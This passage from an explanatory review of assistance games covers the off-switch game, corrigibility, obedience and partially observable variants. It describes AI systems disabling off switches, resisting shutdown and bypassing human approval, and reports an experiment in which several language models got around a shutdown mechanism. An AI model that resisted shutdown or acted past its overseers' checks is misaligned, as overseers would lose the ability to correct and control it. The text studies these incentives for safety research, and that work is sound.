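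Many games fail these conditions. In the wine example, the human sometimes has to buy against her taste to signal. In the office-supplies game, she has only three actions to signal infinitely many values of θ.

The block-building results come from calculations and involve no human participants. As Lazarski and Fisac made the human more rational, the literal assistant's probability for the wide shape levelled off at 2b/(1 + b) after a side block, while the pragmatic assistant's approached 1 from every starting belief they tried. But how rational she has to be depends heavily on the starting belief b. Their formulas imply that with b = 1/4, the pragmatic assistant favours the wide shape once the human's β is above about 1.7. With b = 1/100, her β has to be about 270. Someone who wants the tall shape then gains less than 0.02 points by choosing a top block over a side block, and the assistant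 has to assume that she would almost never overlook such a small gain. An ordinary person would therefore struggle to correct even a pragmatic assistant that started out badly wrong.

### When people do not teach

Milli and Dragan's objection to pragmatic assistants concerns people who are not trying to teach. In the block game with b = 1/4, the chance of getting the right shape is as follows.

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
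|---|---|---|
| **Human teaches** | 75% | 100% |
| **Human acts as if alone** | 75% | 62.5% |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, which is right three times in four. The pragmatic assistant is always right with a teacher. But when a person acts as if alone and wants the tall shape, she puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic assistant then builds the wide shape instead.

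Milli and Dragan prove that a similar order holds in every shared-payoff game. A pragmatic assistant does at least as well with a teacher as a literal one does, because the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a teacher. A literal assistant does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who acts as if alone, because the teacher has adapted to it. A literal assistant also does at least as well as a pragmatic one with someone who acts as if alone, because the literal assistant is the best response to that person.

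They conclude that the literal assistant is safer, and its worst case is indeed better. But a designer usually can't choose the human, so the decision also depends on what share of people teach. In the block game with b = 1/4, the pragmatic assistant is right more often if over a third of people teach. If b is greater than 1/3, the two assistants respond to her block in the same way, so the choice between them makes no difference.

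Milli and Dragan's data from real people pose a bigger problem for pragmatic assistants than their theorem does. The data came from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points when stepped on, which made eight possible reward functions. In one condition, participants played normally and earned money only for their own points. In the other, they also earned money for the points of a learner who would watch their route. Milli and Dragan then tested how often each assistant worked out which colours were safe.

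As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worst with people who had no reason to teach. But it also did slightly worse than the literal assistant with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. It did better than the literal assistant with simulated teachers, so the fault lay in its model of how people teach. Only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach were better described by that model than by a model of someone acting as if alone. Yet when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell only to 90 per cent, still higher than the literal assistant's. The real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways the researchers had not identified.

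A model that predicted the teachers' behaviour better didn't help to infer their goals. Milli and Dragan explain that predicting actions from goals is a different task from inferring goals from actions, and that inferring goals depends on how likely an action is under one goal compared with another. In their small worked example, the first model gives nine observed actions four times the probability that the second does, but it gives the correct goals a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second.

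Lazarski and Fisac replied in 2026 that a pragmatic assistant gives the human more control even if its model of her is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what she does. This is true in the block game with b = 1/4, where someone who wants the wide shape can never get it from the literal assistant, but the pragmatic assistant will build either shape for anyone who knows which block to place. However, the reply doesn't explain why the pragmatic assistant did no better with real teachers. People also benefit from the extra control only if they discover how the assistant reads them. Milli and Dragan suggest making assistants that are easier to teach instead. Malik and colleagues' kitchen offers some support, since even a literal assistant could do perfectly there with a good teacher.

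### Learning a code through repeated play

People who use an assistant every day could learn from experience how it interprets their actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this in their repeated game. In each round, the human sees a new θ and acts, and then the assistant responds. Unlike the assistant in CIRL, theirs sees the reward after each round, but not the rewards its other actions would have produced. The human can work those out because she knows θ.

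They measure success by assistance regret. After T rounds, this is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most reward over the same T rounds, and α is the fraction of that reward that the players aim for. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

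Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the human and the assistant separate learning algorithms whose regret, with α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. If each round is worth at most 1, the average shortfall per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of actions.

They can't aim higher for computational reasons. Suppose the human can only ring a bell, up to ten times, and the assistant can cook any of a hundred dishes, each of which would satisfy her in some moods. The assistant needs one dish for each number of rings. The best menu is the ten dishes that together satisfy her in the most moods, but there are more than 17 trillion possible menus. The assistant can instead pick the dish that satisfies the most moods, then the dish that adds the most new ones, and so on. This always achieves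 at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible total, because a dish never adds more moods later than it would have added earlier.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every game of their kind has the same diminishing returns, which is why an efficient algorithm can reach 63 per cent. But the menu problem is one of these games, so solving them in general is at least as hard. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to tell whether some menu of a given size satisfies every mood or every such menu satisfies less than a fraction just above 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent). A pair of efficient learners that beat 63 per cent could tell these cases apart. Because the learners may act at random, this would imply that RP equals NP, where RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes.

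The other obstacle is coordination, because the best policy for each player depends on what the other is doing, and both are still learning. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run an algorithm that plans for both players and follow her half of the plan. The assistant runs an ordinary learning algorithm for each action the human might take. They show that the pair's regret is at most the regret of the plan plus the regret added while the assistant catches up each time the plan changes. The human should therefore change her policy rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly.

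The players can cut regret to roughly T^(1/2) if they agree on a code before they start. When the human's plan changes, she plays a secret random sequence of actions to alert the assistant, then encodes its new policy in further actions. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. But the code requires a prior agreement that real pairs lack, and even without it, the human has to run a sophisticated planning algorithm. The result shows what two well-designed learners could achieve, and it would apply more naturally to a pair of AI systems than to a person and her assistant.

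The guarantee also requires that the sequence of θs doesn't depend on how the players behave. In one game with three possible wishes and two signals, an adversary who chooses each θ after seeing how they have played so far can keep the players at least 1/6 per round below the best fixed pair on average, however long they play. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a person whose wishes change in response to the assistant, even if she isn't an adversary.

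### Helping without working out the goal

An assistant can sometimes find what the human wants without seeing any rewards or forming any belief about θ. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) and *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) study an assistant that sees only actions. One possible use is an exoskeleton that helps someone walk. The wearer adjusts her gait to save effort, and the exoskeleton can observe her movements but not measure her effort directly.

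In this method, the helper commits to a rule that sets how far it will move for each unit the human moves. The human settles where her cost is lowest under that rule, and the helper starts again from there with a different rule. This is like two people searching for the lowest point of a valley when only the human can feel the slope. The helper chooses a straight path through the place where they are standing, the human walks to the lowest point along it, and the helper chooses another path from there.

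Suppose a human chooses x, a helper chooses u, and the cost is x² + u². They start at x = 1 and u = 1, where the cost is 2. The helper first holds u at 1, and the human moves to x = 0, which lowers the cost to 1. The helper then changes u by the same amount as she changes x. She settles at x = −1/2, which brings both u and the cost to 1/2. If the helper keeps alternating between these two rules, the cost halves each time, although the helper never learns what the cost is.

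Isa and colleagues prove that their 2026 algorithm converges for a broad class of smooth costs. The main condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, rules out local minima where the human could get stuck above the lowest cost. In the 2026 poster for the paper, Isa adds that the helper's paths must line up well enough with the direction of decreasing cost. The gap between the current cost and the minimum then shrinks on average by a constant factor per round. If the human's responses are noisy, the process stops improving at some distance from the minimum. A helper that reacts more strongly to her movements makes faster progress but amplifies the noise.

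The 2025 experiments tested an earlier version of the algorithm on people recruited online. Each participant moved a mouse to keep a circle as small as possible, while the algorithm controlled a second input that also affected the circle's size. In the simplest version, 80 people started from eight different points, and over ten rounds the algorithm's estimates moved close to the minimum, much as simulations had predicted. Results were similar for three further groups of 20 people, in versions where one or both players controlled two inputs. The main limitation, which Isa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experimenters chose what to minimize and showed it to the participants. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can find a goal people are clearly pursuing, but they don't test whether it can find people's own preferences.

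This helper doesn't need to choose between a literal and a pragmatic reading of the human, but it still assumes that she settles wherever best serves her objective under the current rule. If she deliberately overshot to show it where she wanted to go, it would treat the overshoot as where she wanted to stop. It also learns by putting her through worse settings on the way to better ones. That may be acceptable for an exoskeleton that adjusts over many steps, but it doesn't work for a decision that the assistant makes only once and nobody can undo.

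## The off-switch game and the case for deference

Before an assistant takes an irreversible action, it could announce its plan and give the human a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an assistant would choose to do this. The paper responds to the worry that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

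The assistant moves first. It has in mind an action worth U to the human, compared with 0 for doing nothing. It can:

- Act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
- Switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- Wait. It tells the human what it plans to do, and she either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the assistant off, for a payoff of 0.

Both players receive the payoff, as in any assistance game. The human knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it.

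### Why waiting pays

Suppose the human always chooses well. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting earns either U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never worse than acting, which earns U, or switching off, which earns 0. Because this is true for every possible U, it is also true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is what the assistant expects from waiting, and the right side is the most it can expect if it decides alone.

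For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, so an assistant deciding alone would switch itself off. If it waits, the human allows the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, which is worth 6 on average. If the probability of the good case rises to 0.95, an assistant deciding alone would act, but waiting is still slightly better.

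| Probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

Let G be the amount the good case adds to the average (6 in the first example and 9.5 in the second), and let L be the amount the bad case subtracts (8 in the first and 1 in the second). An assistant that would otherwise switch itself off gains G by waiting, and one that would otherwise act avoids losing L. The more confident the assistant is, the less it gains by waiting, but it gains something unless it is certain whether the action is good.

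Waiting has a higher expected payoff than acting or switching off only because the human's choice depends on U. If the switch were triggered at random, the expected payoff of waiting would be a fraction of the action's average value, which can't be more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who will use it well.

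The argument assumes that the assistant's payoff is the same as the human's, that its prior includes the truth, that the human chooses well enough, that asking her has no downside, and that the assistant maximises expected utility. Critics have challenged all five assumptions.

### Deference, obedience and corrigibility

The theorem is about deference, which means leaving a decision to the human when the assistant could have made it alone. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies obedience, which it defines as the probability that a robot follows an order. An assistant that never asks permission but stops as soon as it is told to is obedient but not deferential.

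Corrigibility requires more than allowing shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) takes four requirements from earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to stop anyone from pressing it, doesn't press it itself, and builds other systems only if they also obey shutdown commands. An assistant could meet all four requirements and still do a great deal of harm before anyone pressed the button.

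In the off-switch game, the AI's deference is a by-product of wanting to serve the human while being unsure how. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility a system's only goal, because a second goal, such as curing cancer, would give it reasons to resist correction.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. In the first example, waiting is then worth

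6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off only if e is below 3/7, or about 0.43. In the second example, waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, which is more than acting is worth only if e is below about 0.095. In general, the assistant waits if e is less than the smaller of G and L, divided by their sum. This limit is never more than a half, and it falls towards zero as the assistant becomes more confident.

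If the human makes too many mistakes, an unsure assistant switches itself off, which is inconvenient, but a confident one acts without asking, which the off switch was supposed to prevent.

The confident assistant also has the most reason to bypass an overcautious human. If a human allows everything, waiting earns exactly as much as acting, and it can earn less only if she stops good actions. In the second example, the assistant would wait for a human who never stops a good action and catches only one bad action in a hundred, but not for one who catches every bad action and stops more than about one good action in ten.

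In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) give separate probabilities to the human's two possible mistakes, stopping a good action and allowing a bad one. They conclude that the assistant's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case.

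However, those five numbers are enough only if the size of U doesn't affect how often she errs. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025), an assistant thinks that a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value in between equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user always answers correctly. If she answers wrongly more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, regardless of how much she likes the hotel, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

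Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model an error-prone human as Boltzmann-rational. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), so most of her mistakes concern actions that hardly matter to her. By the same calculation, she can be wrong nearly 8 per cent of the time before the assistant stops waiting. Neth's limit is still a fair warning, because people also make mistakes about things that matter greatly to them, as when they mishear a question or deceive themselves about what they want.

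If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its gain from waiting is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the chance that she overrules what the assistant would have done alone. Waiting is therefore worth more when the assistant is less sure and her choices follow U more closely. Their example of when waiting isn't worth it is a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car has the information to choose correctly and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show him an off switch.

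A designer might try to strengthen the assistant's incentive to wait by making it less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened the incentive but made the assistant less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth points out that an assistant can have reason to hear the human's answer but not to defer to it. If the hotel user is wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel even if she said no. Her refusal would have only about a 16 per cent chance of being a mistake, but a hotel she likes is worth 45 to her on average, and one she dislikes is worth −5. A referee objected that an assistant in this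 position is right not to defer. Neth agrees that this may be true if the assistant's prior is reasonable, but the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify the human's preferences correctly, and specifying a prior over them is presumably just as hard.

Adding a second assistant can make deference harder to predict. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied two assistants that could each act or ask the human for guidance. The assistants were unsure whether each had a best action regardless of what the other did, or whether their interests conflicted as in rock-paper-scissors. In some of these games, an assistant became more likely to ask for guidance as the human became less rational.

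### Following orders

In Milli and colleagues' model, the human gives an order at every step and the assistant decides whether to follow it. An assistant that follows every order can do no better than the human giving them, but one that uses all her past orders to estimate θ can sometimes tell when she has made a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model of her, the best policy does at least as well on average as blind obedience. The two are the same only if she is perfectly rational. As the assistant learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

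This result supports disobedience only if the assistant's model of the human's preferences is right. Milli and colleagues simulated a human who cared about several features of each action, and varied which features the assistant's model included. An assistant whose model was missing some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. With extra, irrelevant features, the assistant was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

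They also propose a test for missing features. The assistant obeys its first ten orders and checks whether some set of preferences could make each order the best choice. If it often can't find such preferences, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

Carey describes an assistant that would pass this test and still be dangerous. Suppose it can't tell a good action from a bad one. During the trial period the human always orders the good action, and the assistant concludes that it has predicted her perfectly. Afterwards, it keeps choosing the bad one, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down again.

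### The wrong payoff

Waiting also benefits the assistant only if it shares the human's payoff. Suppose an assistant is certain that an action is worth 10 by its own standard. It gets 10 if it acts, but if it waits, it gets 10 only when the human allows the action. Any chance that she will refuse is therefore a reason to disable the switch.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that nobody knows how to give a modern AI system the right payoff. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his argument and prints his exchange with Russell. Developers train systems by rewarding behaviour, which leaves no obvious place to put an instruction such as "maximise the human's utility, which you don't know yet". Russell replied that this may be true of systems based purely on deep learning, but that programmers can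 specify what a search program looks for, and that the game-playing system AlphaZero is partly a search program. Yudkowsky accepted this for simple goals in simple environments, such as winning at Go, but doubted that it would work for goals in the outside world, which a system knows only through its sensors.

Today's language models don't behave as if they were playing the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned models that they would be shut down when they started their next task. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which usually takes precedence over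 what the user types. These results show that good assistants don't acquire deference automatically, but they aren't evidence against the theorem, because nobody built these models to satisfy its assumptions.

Even an assistant designed to share the human's payoff could have an error in its code. In Carey's main example, the assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer typed a plus instead of a minus, in which case the assistant values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

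With this error, the risky action looks better than the safe one for both values of θ. If the human orders the safe action, the assistant can only conclude that she has made a slip. In one case in twenty, the code is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, which the other cases can't offset because none is worth more than 2.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the assistant can decide whether to obey it. Carey therefore considers an assistant with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human orders the safe action and shuts the assistant down if it takes the risky one. She earns 1 when the code is right and 0 when it's wrong, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty assistant can find a way to reach the risky outcome without triggering the switch, it does so, and the average is negative again.

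Rewarding the assistant for shutting down doesn't solve this problem either. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed assistant shuts itself down. If the reward equals what the assistant would otherwise have received, the assistant is nearly indifferent to being shut down and will avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit.

Adam Gleave, who co-wrote *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, defends the inventors of CIRL, writing that, as far as he knows, they never believed it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions, and that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. This is fair, but people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system and that the system has no incentive to remove. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described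 within CIRL, so his proposal would add to assistance games rather than replace them.

### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the assistant can learn about U only by waiting for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the assistant had other sources of information, it might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

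In the first example, waiting for a human who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth 6 − 0.7 = 5.3. Suppose the assistant could instead block the switch and learn U for itself, which would reduce its payoff by 0.5. It would then act only if U was positive, which is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so it would rather block the switch.

Yudkowsky calls the general version of this the problem of fully updated deference. An assistant defers because the human knows something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from her, it loses that reason. It can also foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now so it can finish learning and act on what it finds. *Astral Codex Ten* illustrates the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI asks people what the colour is, and once they answer "red", it no longer needs them.

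Russell replied that this AI must have started with a prior that gave zero probability to people wanting anything other than paperclips. With a broad enough prior, it would never become certain of something so wrong. He also argued that continuing to observe is an action the human might want to stop, for example if it used scarce resources, so the AI would ask before doing that too. And if the AI ended up with an objective only slightly different from the human's, and gave her 99.9 per cent of what she could have had, she would probably still be far better off than without it.

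Yudkowsky answered that an AI would stop deferring once it expected that further evidence wouldn't be worth gathering, even if it was still uncertain. He believes that any rule people now know how to write down would leave the AI with an estimate far from what humans value. If someone found a perfect rule, the AI would be safe to leave in charge, but it still wouldn't let anyone switch it off or edit the rule.

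Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's argument about observation depends on the same question. The assistant has reason to ask before it observes only if it thinks it might learn something from the human's answer, and an assistant with the wrong prior may think it already knows why the human is objecting. This is Carey's problem again, except that the assistant may also start to resist before it has finished learning.

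Gleave accepts that full updating is dangerous when the model is wrong. For example, an AI that believes someone loves vanilla ice cream may attribute her request for chocolate to a reluctance to admit her plain tastes. But if the AI has learned her preferences perfectly, he suggests, the loss of deference may not matter.

### More rounds and costly questions

Freedman and Gleave extended the off-switch game by letting the assistant make more than one proposal. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the assistant has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. In a game with one round, it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it expects to do better by treating her instruction only as a rejection of the proposal, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposes the other action.

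One solution is to let the human reply "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". She says "wait" if another action might be good, so if she says "shut down", the assistant can infer that nothing it could do would help. This works as long as she uses "wait" and "shut down" as the assistant expects. If she says "shut down" because she is frightened and hasn't considered the other action, the assistant will wrongly infer that the action wouldn't help.

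When the assistant can plan many steps ahead, the human is also more likely to misjudge its proposals, so it has more reason to ignore her. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave suggest that it could ask about one small step at a time. A commenter objected that small steps aren't always easy to judge. If an AI asked for approval of every bit it sent over the internet, nobody could tell what the message would do. One of the two researchers agreed that this was a serious concern and that nobody knew how to choose the right step size.

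Asking about every small step also takes up a lot of the human's time. A question is worth asking only if the burden of answering it is smaller than the assistant's gain from waiting, which is 6 points in the first example, 1 in the second and 0.5 for the hotel. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut down before picking up a mug or touching a cushion. Such a robot would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be useless. The best assistant sometimes acts without asking, so it isn't corrigible in the strict sense of the off-switch game.

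They argue that this behaviour may be good enough. An assistant that acts without asking when it is fairly sure, but stops when someone tells it to, is unlikely to do what its principal objects to. Gleave says he would prefer it to one that asks every time, if its confidence is justified. However, errors that do little harm on average can still include a rare disaster, and an assistant that underestimates that risk will also underestimate the value of asking.

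The same commenter argued that the danger is the assistant having a wrong model of the human, rather than the human being irrational. If the assistant knew exactly how she tended to go wrong, it could correct for her mistakes and still learn from her. The author who replied agreed, and preferred methods that tolerate a wrong model, since nobody could reduce the model's errors to zero.

All these versions assume that the human understands what the assistant proposes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers an assistant that knows things the human doesn't.

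### Other ways of making decisions

The theorem about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that neither condition is safe to assume. Exact updating is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case, and real systems will have to approximate it. An agent that thinks it might update wrongly can sometimes do better by refusing free information.

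Some agents also give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In an extreme case, an assistant might consider only the worst outcome. In the first example, the worst result of switching itself off is 0. If there is any chance the human will wrongly allow the action, the worst result of waiting is −20, so this assistant would switch itself off rather than ask her. A referee suggested that developers could avoid building such agents. Neth replies that many people are averse to risk and would want their assistants to be too.

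Neth presents a dilemma. We can prove that an assistant will defer if we make strong assumptions about it, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions, and we can prove very little from weaker ones that cover more systems. This is a good objection to calling an assistant "provably beneficial" without saying what the proof assumes. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to ask, which Neth doesn't dispute.

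Benavoli and colleagues focus on how the human makes decisions. Most models assume that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But she may be unable to compare some options. In their customer-service example, a shop employee must decide whether to give a refund, and the outcomes differ in what they cost the shop and whether they follow its returns policy. She may have no fixed way to weigh money against policy.

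If someone forces her to choose between options she can't compare, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to an assistant that assumes she can compare everything, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Suppose she flips a coin in the third of cases where she can't compare the options, and always answers correctly in the rest. The assistant will think she is wrong one time in six. That is more than the confident assistant in the second example will tolerate, so it will stop asking her, even about choices she is sure of.

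When developers train language models, they collect this kind of data by showing people two answers and asking which is better, usually without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that assistants need to be able to represent incomplete preferences. They also prove that a human who sometimes errs can keep control only if the assistant explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility. They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for treating an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. That assumption is odd, but it has little effect on the calculation, because when there are only two options the wrong choice is always the one with less utility.

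Allowing people to say "I can't compare these" would stop the assistant from mistaking hesitation for error, but the assistant would still have to either act or not, and that answer wouldn't tell it which to do. Benavoli and colleagues handle shutdown separately by ranking shutdown instructions above every other task, so the assistant has a reason to obey even when it has nothing left to learn.

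## The file-deletion game and hidden information on both sides

In the off-switch game, the human knows how good the action is, so the assistant has nothing to tell her. In practice, an assistant often knows things its user doesn't, for example because it has read code or a contract that she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber and colleagues, extends the game to such cases.

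At the start, a state of the world is drawn at random, and each player gets a private observation that may reveal part of it. The players then have the same choices as in the original game and receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead. Asking does not reduce the payoff, the game lasts one round, and the human is perfectly rational, so the conditions seem ideal for the AI to defer to the human.

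### Deleting files

A human wants help deleting some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code to delete them. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

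| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the question. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The pair therefore get 0 in both version 1.0 cases and either −1 or +5 in the two version 2.0 cases. All four cases are equally likely, so the average is 1.

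The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking, which is worth +1 on average. If it asked about legacy code, she would allow it only on version 2.0, where it fails. The assistant should still ask about modern code, because she will stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. Even with full information, the players would average only 2.

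So an assistant that shares the human's goal exactly, and knows that she is perfectly rational, can still have a reason to bypass her. Bypassing her earns her more in the model, but Garber and colleagues argue that a model's payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 really has a payoff of −11, because it also damages a backup, and that only she knows this. Running legacy code without asking would then have an average payoff of −0.75. If the assistant always asked, she would refuse on both versions, and the payoff would be 0.

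### Better information, less deference

The game is simpler when one player's observation is redundant, meaning that it adds no information about the state to the other player's observation. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits. In either case the better-informed player can decide alone, even if neither knows the whole state. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case. Yudkowsky's fully updated assistant, which has learned everything the human could tell it, is an example of the second.

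An assistant does not always defer more when the human learns more or when the assistant knows less. One variant of the file game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

At first the human can see only the first digit of her version number. She refuses to run the code if the digit is 1, because running it would then be worth −0.75 on average, and agrees if it is 2. The assistant does best to ask about both types of code, which gives the pair an average payoff of 1.

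Now suppose she can see the whole version number. She still refuses on version 1.0, but on version 1.1 the code is worth +0.5 on average, so she agrees, which is right for code B but wrong for code A. If the assistant asks about code A, she now allows the −2 case as well as the +3 case, for a total of +1 over the three versions. Running code A without asking gives +1 − 2 + 3 = +2, so the assistant stops asking about it. The average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant kept asking every time.

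Giving the assistant less information can also backfire by making it ask less often. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant offers to fix a programmer's bugs, which always helps a novice but helps an expert only when there are many bugs. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks in the first two cases and fixes them without asking in the third. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. Asking in the combined case would lose the expert's gain from fixing many bugs (+2) to avoid a smaller loss from fixing some (−1).

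In both examples, the players' information limits which cases they can pick out for action. New information lets them pick out a better set, which may require more asking or less. Having more information can never lower the best payoff they can achieve, so payoff and deference can move in opposite directions.

A few extra words can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant may see any of three things and can't send messages. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, it does best to ask every time. If it can choose between two messages, it uses them to distinguish the first two things for the human, and acts alone on the third. With three messages it can tell her everything, and always asking is optimal again. The first two things can be as rare as one likes, so one extra message can take the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. (With the payoffs the paper prints, always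 asking actually ties for best when there are two messages, but raising one payoff slightly breaks the tie.)

Letting the human send messages can make the assistant wait less often or more often. If she can tell it everything she has seen, it never needs to wait. But in another example, it waits more often when she can send a single bit than when she can send nothing.

Garber and colleagues don't establish how often games like these arise outside their paper. Their examples show that a designer can't count on more information to produce more deference, but they don't show that it usually produces less.

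### A question as a warning

When the assistant asks only about modern code, the human learns from the question which code it has. This makes no difference in the file game, because she would give the same answers anyway. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case where what the human learns this way is decisive.

A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a fault, so she values the grab at

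0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

Asking her lowers the payoff by 100. If she treats the question as routine, she will say yes, because yes yields 49 and no yields 0. The robot can predict this, so it brings the shelf down without asking to avoid that loss. She would intervene on her own judgement only if she thought a fault was more than about 34 per cent likely.

If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she says no. The robot gives a probability of one half that she minds accidents this much. When there is a fault, asking is still worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Asking would be worthwhile if that probability were anything above about 12 per cent, however rare faults are.

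Tong concludes that designers should make an assistant's questions credible, for example by having it ask rarely. This is another argument against the household robot that asks before touching each cushion, since its owner would learn to say yes without thinking. But part of the problem comes from the rules of Tong's game, which only let the robot go ahead or ask. A real robot could presumably also leave the item on the shelf.

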